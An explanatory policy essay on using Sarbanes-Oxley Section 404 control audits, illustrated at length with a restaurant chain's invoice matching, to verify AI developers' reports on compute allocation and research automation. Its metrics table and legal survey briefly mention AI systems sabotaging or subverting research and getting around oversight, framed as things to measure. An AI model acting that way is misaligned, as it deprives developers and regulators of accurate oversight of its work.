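# Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 internal control audits as a template for AI developer reporting

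## What AI developers would report, and what it means to audit a report

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 in response to accounting scandals, requires public companies to examine the procedures that produce their financial statements. Larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to examine those procedures. In 2026, lawmakers and researchers want AI developers to report how they divide their computing power and how much of their research AI already does. These numbers come from internal systems that outsiders cannot see. Section 404 is a possible model for checking them, because its auditors examine the process behind a number as well as the number.

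### Research automation and the demand for figures

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development (R&D). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments (largely writing code and preparing data), running them, and analysing the results. A developer can automate a little of this, by asking a model for hypotheses, or have teams of AI agents do all four stages.

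Compute allocation is how a developer splits its computing power among serving customers, training, experiments and internal use of its own models. This split tends to change as research is automated. AI agents run on the same chips as everything else, so a developer that gives them more research to do will probably use a larger share of its chips to run its own models internally.

By early 2026, AI was generating half of the new code at Google. The Institute for Progress (IFP), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026), cites statements from OpenAI and Anthropic leaders predicting full automation of AI research in 2028. It also describes a project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% performance improvement on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget. METR, a research organisation that measures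 what AI agents can do, forecasts that AI will be able to take over more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. It is harder to tell whether AI's growing role in research is already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

Outsiders care because the effects could be good or bad. Chan and colleagues point out that faster research might bring dangerous capabilities before the defences against them, and that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. They also describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much human oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, since AI agents leave detailed logs and can help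 with reviewing, or widen it if agents produce more code and experiments than people can read.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development internationally. IFP interprets this as setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated research and encouraging a developer that crosses one to move chips and staff to safety work or to serving customers. Applying such a threshold requires a figure to compare against it, and a company whose figure is close to the threshold has a reason to adjust it in its own favor.

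Public tests of AI models cannot supply these figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that benchmarks reveal a lot about what systems can do but nothing about how much they speed up AI development, so that evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a snapshot of how much of its R&D is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

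An auditor could check a developer's measured productivity gain without resolving disagreement about what that gain implies for AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress through staff productivity would take gains roughly ten times larger than those it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, and its author guesses that staff working about five times faster would be enough.

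### The proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics and group them by method as experimental, survey-based, operational or organisational. For an auditor, it matters more whether a figure comes from a company record, a repeatable test or someone's opinion. The feasibility and sensitivity ratings below come from Chan and colleagues. Sensitivity means how much a company or its staff would mind sharing the figure.

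| No. | Metric | Where the figure comes from | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI performance on AI R&D tests | Test | High | Low |
| 2 | The same tests, with AI against humans and mixed teams | Test | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3 | Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Test | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4 | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Test | High | Low to moderate |
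| 5 | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Test | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6 | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Survey | High | Low |
| 7 | AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Survey | Low to moderate | High |
| 8 | How researchers spend their time | Count from records (tracking software) | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9 | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Count from records, plus judgement | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
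| 10 | Incidents of AI subverting real research | Count from records, plus judgement | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11 | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Count from records, plus judgement | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| 12 | Distribution of compute usage | Count from records | Moderate to high | High |
| 13 | Compute costs as a share of R&D spending | Count from records | High | Moderate |
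| 14 | List of actions AI may take, and the approval each needs | Company records | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Metric 12 is compute allocation. Chan and colleagues expect companies to already track compute meticulously for cost management and planning, so the raw data should exist. But a person or classifier still has to put each job into a category, such as pre-training, evaluation, experiments, internal use or service to customers, and two companies with different workflows may sort the same job differently. The scheme in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) also starts with raw records, with each company logging all its workloads in a database before anyone publishes a breakdown.

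Metric 13 divides the compute costs of R&D by total R&D spending, including labour. It is simpler to produce, since most of the work is ordinary accounting, but harder to interpret. The share might rise because AI is replacing researchers, chips became more expensive, or the company did a bigger training run.

Staff surveys are easy to run, and companies don't much mind sharing the results, but an auditor could confirm only that the company asked the questions properly and added up the answers correctly. Nobody can confirm that a researcher who reports saving ten hours a week really saved ten.

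Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of these figures would be hard to verify because companies would collect them themselves, and that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest outside corroboration and confidential reporting to governments, and they list compute distribution and compute's share of spending among the promising candidates. Compute distribution is one of only two metrics they rate as highly sensitive. This sensitivity is an argument for an auditor, who can examine records the company would never publish and sign a conclusion that the company can make public.

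### What developers must report in December 2026

AI developers' existing reporting duties concern risk. No law in force requires them to report how they allocate compute or how much of their research is done by AI.

IFP reached much the same finding for the United States in August 2026. It lists information that would help outsiders understand automated research, including breakdowns of compute usage, how often humans review the work, and how much compute goes to AI-designed and human-designed experiments. It concludes that the vast majority of this information falls under no disclosure requirement. The EU AI Act does require some disclosure of the compute used to train a model, according to Chan and colleagues, but a total for one model does not show how the developer divides all its compute. Outsiders also cannot check the US federal government's framework for frontier developers, meaning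 those that build the most advanced models, because the government has not made the rules public, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state.

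The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers will have to send a new office in the Department of Financial Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they and the office agree on another schedule. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. False statements about catastrophic risk count as violations unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The act also lets the office consider further reporting requirements, so New York could conceivably ask for automation figures without a new statute.

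**European Union.** The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, also covers internal use and asks signatories for risk reports.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which, like the others, is built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

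All of these leave the content of a risk summary largely to the developer. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single reporting standard that would satisfy California, New York and the EU code. Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release; Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Under the guide, a developer would write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would set out specified risk indicators and argue why the deployment is safe. The guide lists auditors among its intended readers, and a common format would help them. But a risk report is mostly argument, and an auditor can check the facts it cites much more easily than its conclusion that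 the model is safe.

Congress has come closest to asking for automation figures in the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced in the House in August. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) signs agreements with developers to test models before release. The bill would let NIST sign one only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far AI had contributed to building the model. The disclosure might include any metric the developer keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of how much work AI did without human review, and a description of the method behind the estimate. The bill does not provide for anyone to check the answers, although the description of the method would give a checker a starting point.

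The bill would also keep participation voluntary and create no new mandates, as Rep. Harrigan's office stresses. The answers would go to a Commerce Department centre whose political independence is in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff had been reporting informally to a White House office.

Advocates disagree about whether figures of this kind should be compulsory. IFP wants companies to publish them and thinks the commercial and geopolitical concerns are manageable, but it recommends against a legal mandate, which it would reserve for matters such as risk management and incident reports. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require the largest developers to file confidential quarterly disclosures on research automation, and another within four business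 days of any material change. ARI modeled these on the 10-Q and 8-K forms that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The filings would rely on auditable measures, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work, supplemented by developers' own estimates. The FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026, would add confidential federal reports on internal-use risk and has its own provisions on audits.

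ARI's position seems stronger if governments intend to act on the figures. A company that publishes voluntarily can stop when a number becomes awkward, and an auditor has no standing to object.

### What an audit is

People who work on AI often use "audit" for any outside examination of a model, including attempts to make it misbehave. Accountants use the word more narrowly, mainly for attestation, in which an independent auditor signs a conclusion on a statement that someone else has made.

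A hypothetical developer has 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. An accelerator-hour is one chip available or in use for one hour, so the developer has 220.8 million accelerator-hours over the 92 days of a third quarter. It states that 21% of them, about 46 million, went to internal use of its own models. The developer, not the auditor, writes this statement.

An auditor also needs criteria, the agreed rules for judging a figure. Criteria for compute allocation would have to settle whether idle chips count, whether an hour on an old chip is worth an hour on a new one, and whether safety staff running a model to test it counts as internal use or evaluation. Suppose such tests took 5 million accelerator-hours and the company had filed them under evaluation. Moving them to internal use would raise the share from 21% to just over 23%. The arithmetic is right in both cases,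 so without criteria an auditor could not call either figure wrong. Financial auditors have accounting standards that people have argued over for decades, but compute allocation has nothing comparable yet.

The auditor then gathers evidence. For this developer it might include logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips, invoices from cloud providers, an inventory of the chips, and a sample of jobs that the auditor traces back to the people who launched them. The auditor can use this evidence in two broad ways. In substantive testing, the auditor checks the reported amounts directly, for instance by reclassifying a sample of jobs and comparing the result with the company's. The other way is to test controls, which are steps built into a process to prevent errors or to catch and correct them. Examples are a rule that no job starts without a category label, or a weekly reconciliation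 of labelled hours against the chip inventory. If the controls work, errors should be rare, and the auditor needs to recheck fewer jobs.

The auditor's last step is to give a conclusion at one of two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the auditor does enough work to state positively that the figure is free of material error, meaning error large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on it. This confidence is high but not absolute, since auditors work from samples and a determined group of insiders can deceive them. Limited assurance rests on less work, mostly questions to staff and checks on whether the numbers are plausible beside one another, and the auditor concludes only that nothing they found suggests a material error. Public companies in the United States get reasonable assurance on their annual accounts and only a limited assurance review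 on their quarterly ones. If AI developers filed on the 10-Q pattern and auditors treated the filings in the same way, the quarterly figures would carry only limited assurance.

### Section 404 and the question

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 after a run of accounting scandals. Enron, an energy company, had collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its books, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. WorldCom, a telephone company, followed in 2002. Section 404(a) requires the management of a public company to assess and report on its internal control over financial reporting, meaning the controls intended to make its financial statements reliable. Section 404(b) requires larger public companies to have an outside auditor attest to those controls too. The auditor does this alongside the usual audit of the accounts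 and gives two opinions: a figures opinion, that the reported figures are free of material error, and a controls opinion, that the process producing them is well designed and works.

An auditor might be able to test an AI developer's controls over its records of compute allocation and research automation, as Section 404 auditors do for financial reporting. There is some reason to expect the process to be easier to audit than the figures. Many automation figures are estimates with no true value to compare them with, but an auditor can check whether a company labelled its compute jobs, reviewed the labels and kept the records. Even with a sound procedure, a company can report a misleading number if its categories were badly drawn or senior staff bypassed the procedure when it mattered.

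## How a Section 404 audit works, step by step

In a Section 404 audit, the auditor starts from the company's financial statements and works back to the individual controls behind them. A routine example is matching suppliers' invoices to deliveries.

Suppose a chain of 1,000 restaurants buys $800 million of food and supplies a year. Its suppliers send about 400,000 invoices, averaging $2,000 each. When a delivery arrives, kitchen staff count it and enter the quantities on a tablet. The accounting software compares each invoice with the order and the kitchen's record, and pays automatically if the amount billed is within 0.5% of the value of what arrived. Otherwise the software holds the invoice and adds it to an exception report. A clerk then finds out what happened, and a supervisor approves the payment. About 5% of invoices, worth $40 million a year, end up on the report.

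### What management does under Section 404(a)

Section 404(a), as written in the U.S. Code, requires every annual report to include an internal control report, in which management accepts responsibility for the controls and assesses them as of the end of the financial year. The SEC's detailed rule, *Controls and procedures* in the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), requires management to base its evaluation on a recognised framework. Management must also evaluate, every quarter, any change that could materially affect the controls.

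The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) describes one acceptable way to do this. Management works out where a material error could enter the accounts, decides which controls address those risks, and gathers evidence that the controls operate. It doesn't have to document every control. The evidence can come from direct tests or routine monitoring, and in riskier areas management should rely more on people who don't run the control themselves. At a small company, managers may see enough in their daily work. The restaurant chain is too big for that, so its internal auditors would probably test the matching.

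Management can't base its own assessment on the outside auditor's tests, and must confirm to the auditor in writing that it hasn't. It must also keep evidence that a third party could examine.

If a material weakness exists at year-end, the SEC requires management to report that the controls are ineffective. Management can't call them effective "except for" the weakness. If the company finds a weakness during the year and fixes it before year-end, management may still conclude that the controls are effective, though it should consider whether it needs to disclose the weakness and the fix.

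### What executives certify under Sections 302 and 906

Under Section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must also personally sign a certification in every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also certify that they are responsible for the internal controls and have evaluated them within the previous 90 days.

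Under Section 302, the executives also certify that they have disclosed all significant deficiencies and material weaknesses to the auditor and to the audit committee (the directors who oversee the company's accounts). They must also have disclosed any fraud, however small, by staff with a significant role in the controls. For example, if an accounts supervisor was taking money from a supplier and the chain's finance chief knew, the finance chief would have to disclose it whatever the amount.

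Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. The same two executives must certify in a separate written statement that the report fully complies with the securities law on periodic reports and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to $1 million in fines or 10 years in prison, and one who does so wilfully faces up to $5 million or 20 years. The statement doesn't mention controls by name, but an annual report has to include the internal control report, so a false internal control report could presumably matter under Section 906 too.

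### The criteria: COSO

Management and the auditor need to judge whether controls are effective by the same criteria. In the United States, they usually use *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* (2013), published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body. The framework updates a 1992 version and has five components, divided into seventeen principles.

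| Component | Principles, in brief | At the restaurant chain |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | 1–5: integrity and ethical values; a board independent of management; clear reporting lines; competent staff; accountability for control duties | Directors question the finance chief about failures in the matching |
| Risk assessment | 6–9: clear objectives; finding and analysing risks; considering fraud; noticing important changes | Finance staff ask whether a restaurant manager could invent deliveries |
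| Control activities | 10–12: controls that reduce the risks; general controls over technology; policies and procedures | The invoice matching itself |
| Information and communication | 13–15: good information; communication inside the company; communication with outsiders | Delivery records reach the accounting software the same day |
| Monitoring activities | 16–17: checking that the components work; reporting deficiencies to people who can fix them | Internal auditors test the matching and report what they find |

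Under COSO, a restaurant chain chooses its own controls, including how it checks invoices. Someone then has to judge whether all five components are present and working, which the SEC acknowledges is subjective. COSO describes its principles as suitable for all entities and says they can also be used for purposes other than accounting, such as compliance with a particular law.

### From the financial statements to the risks

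Section 404(b) requires a company's outside auditor to attest to the company's internal controls, though smaller listed companies and many newly listed ones are exempt. The auditor follows *AS 2201*, which replaced an earlier standard in 2007. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to oversee the auditors of public companies, sets this standard. The law requires the same firm to audit the company's accounts and attest to its controls, and the firm does both in a single integrated audit.

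The auditor first decides how big an error has to be to matter, and uses that threshold for both halves of the audit. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit. The restaurant chain has a pre-tax profit of $100 million, so the auditor sets the threshold at $5 million.

In every audit, the auditor must next evaluate the controls that affect the whole company, such as the board's oversight and the procedures for closing the books at year-end. If these controls are effective, they can reduce the testing needed for lower-level controls. If one is precise enough to catch a material error by itself, the auditor needn't test anything else for that risk. For example, the chain's head office reviews food costs at each restaurant every month, but it investigates only when they differ from the target by more than two percentage points of sales. Across the chain, that could miss $60 million of errors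 a year, so the auditor can't rely on the review alone.

The auditor then picks the significant accounts, meaning those that could contain a material error. To do this, the auditor considers each account's size, the volume of transactions, the complexity of the accounting, the opportunity for fraud and any changes since last year. Food costs, at $800 million, clearly qualify, as does accounts payable, which is what the chain owes its suppliers.

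For each account, the auditor identifies the relevant assertions, which are claims the company implicitly makes when it reports a number. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* groups them as existence or occurrence, completeness, valuation or allocation, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure. Auditors may use a different list as long as it covers the same risks, and for purchases they often use the one below. The PCAOB suggests that auditors look for likely sources of error by asking "what could go wrong?"

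| Assertion | Meaning for food costs | What could go wrong | Does invoice matching catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The deliveries really happened | A supplier bills for food that never came | Yes |
| Completeness | Every delivery is in the accounts | An invoice gets lost, so nobody records the cost | No |
| Accuracy | The amounts are right | A supplier bills for 50 cases and delivers 40 | Yes |
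| Classification | The costs are in the right account | A clerk records new ovens as food | No |
| Cut-off | The costs are in the right year | December's food appears in January's costs because the invoice came late | No |

Matching therefore does not address three of the five assertions. If an invoice never arrives, the software has nothing to match, so completeness and cut-off need another control. Every month an accountant reviews the deliveries for which no invoice has arrived and records an estimate of what the company owes for them.

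The *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body for auditors, lists arithmetic mistakes, misapplied accounting rules and fraud as possible causes of misstatement. Fraud is usually the hardest for controls to stop. Suppose a restaurant manager confirms deliveries that never came and splits the money with the supplier. The order, invoice and delivery record all agree, so the software pays the invoice. The auditor has to consider whether other controls address this, such as having different people place orders and record deliveries. Senior managers can also bypass controls that work for everyone else (management override), and the auditor must look for controls against that too.

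### Following one transaction and choosing controls

So far the auditor mostly has the company's description of how things work. To check it, they usually do a walkthrough, following a single transaction from its origin to the financial records.

For the restaurant chain, this could be a $2,140 order of chicken for a restaurant in Ohio. The auditor looks at the order, the kitchen's entry on the tablet, the software's comparison, the payment and the ledger entry, using the same screens and documents as the staff. At each important point, they ask the person doing the work what the procedure requires. They should also ask about other cases, such as what happens if the driver won't wait for a count or the kitchen runs out of chicken on a Saturday. If the kitchen runs out, the manager might buy more at a supermarket with a company card. Those purchases would never go through the matching, so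 the auditor would have to find out how much they add up to.

The auditor tests enough controls to cover the risk to each relevant assertion and can skip any that merely duplicate another. For food costs, the restaurant chain's auditor chooses to test the software's automatic match, the clerks' work on the exception report, and the monthly review of deliveries without invoices. The match is a preventive control because it stops a wrong payment before it happens, and the monthly review is a detective control because it finds errors afterward.

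### Testing design, then operation

A control can fail because it was a bad idea or because people don't carry it out, so the auditor tests for each separately.

To test a control's design, the auditor asks whether it would catch a material error if competent people with the right authority operated it as intended. For the automatic match, the answer depends largely on the 0.5% tolerance. The software pays about $760 million of invoices automatically. If every invoice were 0.5% too high, the total error would be $3.8 million, below the $5 million threshold. At a tolerance of 2%, the error could reach $15.2 million, and the control would have a design problem even if the software never malfunctioned. A walkthrough that combines questions, observation and a review of documents is ordinarily enough to test the design.

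To test whether a control operates effectively, the auditor can ask people about it, watch them perform it, inspect the documents it produces, or perform it again independently. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from weakest evidence to strongest, and doesn't accept asking alone. The riskier the control, the more evidence the auditor needs.

Software treats the same case the same way every time, so the auditor might test the automatic match on only one invoice of each type: one that agrees, one with the wrong price, one with a short delivery, and one with no delivery record. The auditor also has to know that nobody has changed the program or raised the tolerance, which means testing the company's general controls over its technology, such as who can alter the software and who approves changes. If those controls work and the program hasn't changed, the auditor may rely on an earlier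 year's test of the match.

The clerks' work on exceptions takes more effort to test because it depends on people. The auditor also has to check the exception report, because a control that uses a system-generated report can't work well if the report is wrong (Center for Audit Quality, 2019). If the software left a thousand held invoices off the list, even careful clerks would miss them. The auditor then draws a sample of exceptions. AS 2201 sets no sample sizes, and when companies asked the SEC for guidance on sampling in management's own tests, it declined because it didn't want one-size-fits-all rules.

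Suppose the auditor picks 40 of the year's 20,000 exceptions and repeats the clerk's work on each, comparing the order, the invoice and the delivery record. The auditor finds no problems in 39 of them. In the other, the clerk reached the right answer but there is no sign that a supervisor approved the payment. The auditor has to consider what this means for the control, and tests another 40, all of which are fine. A control doesn't need a perfect record to count as effective, so the auditor concludes that this one works, and the chain passes.

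The auditor's opinion on controls applies to a single date, the end of the financial year. Testing close to that date gives better evidence, but auditors can't do everything in the last week. If the year ends in December, they might test in September and October and then gather additional evidence for the remaining months. They may also use the work of competent and objective internal auditors at the company, but they should do more of the work themselves where the risk is high.

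When controls test well, the auditor does less substantive testing but must still do some for every relevant assertion. An auditor who checks the amounts and finds no errors can't infer that the controls work, and has to test them directly.

### Rating a failure

The following July, the chain gives its kitchens a new delivery app. The app keeps losing its connection, so many delivery records arrive late or not at all. The share of invoices on hold rises from 5% to 30%, or 60,000 invoices worth $120 million over the second half of the year. The clerks can't keep up. Suppliers threaten to stop deliveries, and the supervisor starts approving held invoices in batches without looking at the delivery records. The auditor tests 40 of the held invoices and finds that nobody checked the delivery in 14.

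This is what the PCAOB calls a deficiency, meaning that a control's design or operation doesn't allow staff to prevent or detect errors in time during their normal work. Here the design is still sound, but the operation has failed. The auditor now has to decide which of three categories of severity the failure belongs in.

| Category | Definition | Whom the auditor must tell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
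| Deficiency | A control doesn't allow staff to prevent or detect errors in time | Management, in writing; the audit committee hears that the auditor has done so | Staff at one restaurant record deliveries without counting them, affecting $800,000 a year |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | The audit committee, in writing | Supervisors skip the delivery check in one region, for $8 million of payments |
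| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error in the annual or interim financial statements | Management and the audit committee, in writing, and then the public through the controls opinion | Supervisors skip the check across the country, for $42 million of payments |

Severity depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how big that error could be. The PCAOB borrows the term "reasonable possibility" from an accounting rule on uncertain losses, and it covers anything more than a remote chance. The auditor doesn't have to estimate this chance as a percentage. To judge the size of the potential error, the auditor looks at the amounts exposed to the failure, including amounts expected in future periods.

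At the restaurant with uncounted deliveries, the year's purchases total less than $5 million, so no error there could be material by itself. In the regional case, more than 60% of the unchecked payments would have to be wrong to reach the threshold. That is possible but unlikely, and the audit committee would still want to know about it. In the national case, the auditor found no check in 14 of 40 invoices, or 35%, which suggests that about $42 million of the $120 million went out unchecked. About 12% of that amount would have to be wrong to reach the threshold, which is plausible when the app is faulty and nobody is checking.

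The auditor then checks whether another control, most likely the monthly review of food costs, would have caught the errors. A compensating control counts only if it is precise enough to catch a material error, and the review can miss $60 million in errors a year.

The company objects that nothing has gone wrong. The auditor gets delivery records from the kitchens for the 14 unchecked invoices and finds that all 14 invoices are correct. The auditor still rates the deficiency a material weakness. Even if 12% of such invoices were wrong, a check of 14 would find no errors about one time in six. In any case, a deficiency's severity depends on whether the controls could reasonably miss an error, not on whether one has happened.

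Several smaller deficiencies can also add up to a material weakness if they affect the same account. Some findings are warning signs by themselves: fraud of any size by senior management, correction of a material error in published financial statements, a material error that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed, or an audit committee that doesn't do its job.

The chain might have avoided this result if it had acted sooner. If it had repaired the app in August and gone back to checking every held invoice, the auditor could have tested several months of normal operation before the year ended. A repair on 20 December would have left too little to test.

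### The opinion

Section 404(b) refers to an attestation of management's assessment, but under AS 2201 the auditor gives an opinion on the controls themselves. In the good year, the opinion would be that the chain "maintained, in all material respects, effective internal control over financial reporting". In the bad year it has to be adverse, because a single material weakness is enough to require that. The auditor's report must define a material weakness and identify the one in question. If management left it out of its own assessment, the auditor has to say so and describe it. If the company won't let the auditor do the necessary work, the auditor must either issue a report declining to give an opinion or resign.

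A company with an adverse opinion on its controls can still get a clean opinion on its figures. At the restaurant chain, the auditor can no longer rely on the invoice matching, so they do more substantive testing. They might trace several hundred invoices back to delivery records and ask suppliers to confirm what they are owed. If this turns up no material error, the chain gets a clean opinion on its figures, and the auditor has to disclose whether the adverse opinion on controls affected that opinion.

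## What a controls opinion proves and what a figures opinion proves

The restaurant chain can fail on its controls and pass on its figures because the two opinions cover different things. The figures opinion covers what the chain owed its suppliers on 31 December and what it earned and spent during the year. The controls opinion covers the process that produced those amounts, and only as it stood on 31 December.

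### One date and a whole year

Suppose the chain had repaired its delivery app at the end of August, in time to earn a clean controls opinion. Supervisors had already approved about $40 million of held invoices in batches in July and August, including roughly $14 million without any check. For the controls opinion, the PCAOB doesn't require auditors to test controls that the company has since replaced.

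The auditor can't ignore July and August when auditing the figures, because that food is in the year's costs. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, an auditor who relies on a control to reduce direct checking needs evidence that it worked for the whole period of reliance. So the auditor can rely on the matching from September, but has to check more of the July and August invoices directly. Someone who read only the controls opinion wouldn't know about the two bad months.

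A clean controls opinion covers the controls as a whole, so the auditor needn't gather enough evidence to vouch for any one of them. The auditor also doesn't have to search for problems less severe than a material weakness, and the report shouldn't state that there were none. The report must include a warning that controls can become inadequate as conditions change. If the repaired app failed again on 10 January, before the auditor signed, and the effect was material, the auditor would add a paragraph about it, but the opinion on the controls as of 31 December would stay clean.

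### The audit risk model

Auditors have a simple model for deciding how much direct checking good controls can save them. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material error. The usual textbook form of the model is:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would miss it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's direct checks would then miss it as well.

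Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%, assuming that a material error will arise unless a control stops it. If the auditor thinks the controls would miss one such error in five, control risk is 20%. Detection risk can then be 5% ÷ (100% × 20%), or 25%, so the direct checks can miss up to one material error in four. If control risk is 100%, they can miss only one in twenty.

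Auditors have to set control risk at 100% when they haven't tested the controls, so a control risk of 100% doesn't necessarily mean the controls are useless.

The chain's food costs show how this affects the amount of checking. They total $800 million, and the threshold for a material error is $5 million, or one dollar in 160. The auditor picks individual dollars at random and checks the invoice each belongs to, so a $4,000 invoice is twice as likely to come up as a $2,000 one. If exactly $5 million is wrong, each pick has a 1 in 160 chance of hitting a wrong dollar, and the chance that all *n* picks miss is (159/160)ⁿ. The auditor needs enough picks to bring that chance down to the detection risk.

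| Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Dollars to pick |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 478 |
| 50% | 10% | 368 |
| 20% | 25% | 222 |
| 10% | 50% | 111 |

Cutting control risk from 100% to 20% reduces the number of invoices the auditor has to check by a little over half. The reduction is smaller than four-fifths because the first invoices checked lower the risk of missing an error much more than the last ones do.

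Real samples would be larger, because under the PCAOB's *AS 2315* auditors should use a lower threshold for a single account than for the accounts as a whole, to leave room for errors elsewhere. A sample of recorded invoices can't reveal deliveries that nobody recorded. To find those, the auditor has to start from a different list, such as payments the chain made after year-end.

The least certain number in the calculation is the 20%. In the good year, the auditor found one lapse in 80 held invoices. If the clerks and supervisors were really slipping up 5% of the time, a sample of 80 would contain no more than one lapse about 9% of the time. That is fairly reassuring, since the PCAOB mentions that an auditor who puts a number on this risk might accept 5% to 10% here. But an invoice without a supervisor's approval may still be correct, so errors are normally rarer than lapses. No formula converts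 one rate into the other, so the auditor has to judge. The PCAOB cautions that the model isn't a complete mathematical formula, and says that some auditors find it useful for planning.

### The four pairs of results

An adverse figures opinion means the auditor thinks the accounts are materially wrong. Each opinion can be clean or adverse, so there are four possible combinations.

| Controls | Figures | How it could happen at the restaurant chain |
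|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | The matching works, and the auditor's direct checks find no material error |
| Adverse | Clean | Supervisors skip the delivery checks, but the figures are right or the chain corrects them in time |
| Adverse | Adverse | The auditor finds a material error that the controls missed, and management refuses to correct it |
| Clean | Adverse | The controls work at year-end, but management refuses to correct a material error from before a repair |

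Clean opinions on both controls and figures are the best result a company can get, but they don't prove that either is sound. Both opinions rest on samples and on one firm's judgement, and some companies that receive them later have to correct their accounts.

**Weak controls, sound figures.** A company with a material weakness usually still publishes sound figures. The weakness may have done no harm, as with the 14 unchecked invoices that all turned out to be correct, or the auditor may have caught the error. Say the auditor finds in January that the chain left $9 million of December deliveries out of its draft accounts. The chain adds them, so the published figures are right. But the chain's own controls would have missed the error, and the PCAOB doesn't count the auditor's work as part of a company's controls.

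In that case, a reader can rely on the annual figures but has less reason to trust the next quarter's, because the same weak process will produce them and the auditor will only review them, not audit them.

Auditors rarely give adverse opinions on both the controls and the figures, mostly because the SEC generally won't accept accounts with an adverse opinion on the figures, so a company has a strong reason to correct them. If the problem were missing evidence, for example because the chain had permanently lost its delivery records, the auditor would probably decline to give an opinion on the figures.

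**Sound controls and wrong figures** are close to a contradiction, since controls that work should have caught the error. The combination is possible because the two opinions cover different dates. The figures opinion normally covers three years of income, so an error could come from a period before the company fixed its controls. Management would also have to refuse to correct the error, and an auditor might well take that refusal as evidence that the controls are bad at the top of the company. I expect almost no company to receive this pair of opinions.

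### Why auditors can't rely on controls alone

If control risk is 5% or less, the formula would allow a detection risk of 100%, which means no direct checking. The rule that auditors must always do some substantive testing prevents this.

The rule exists partly because any control can fail through human error, collusion or management override. The PCAOB expects more direct evidence where an account is especially exposed to these problems. The other reason is that the auditor may misjudge the controls. A sample of 80 invoices can miss the bad ones by chance, and an auditor who did no other testing would not discover the mistake.

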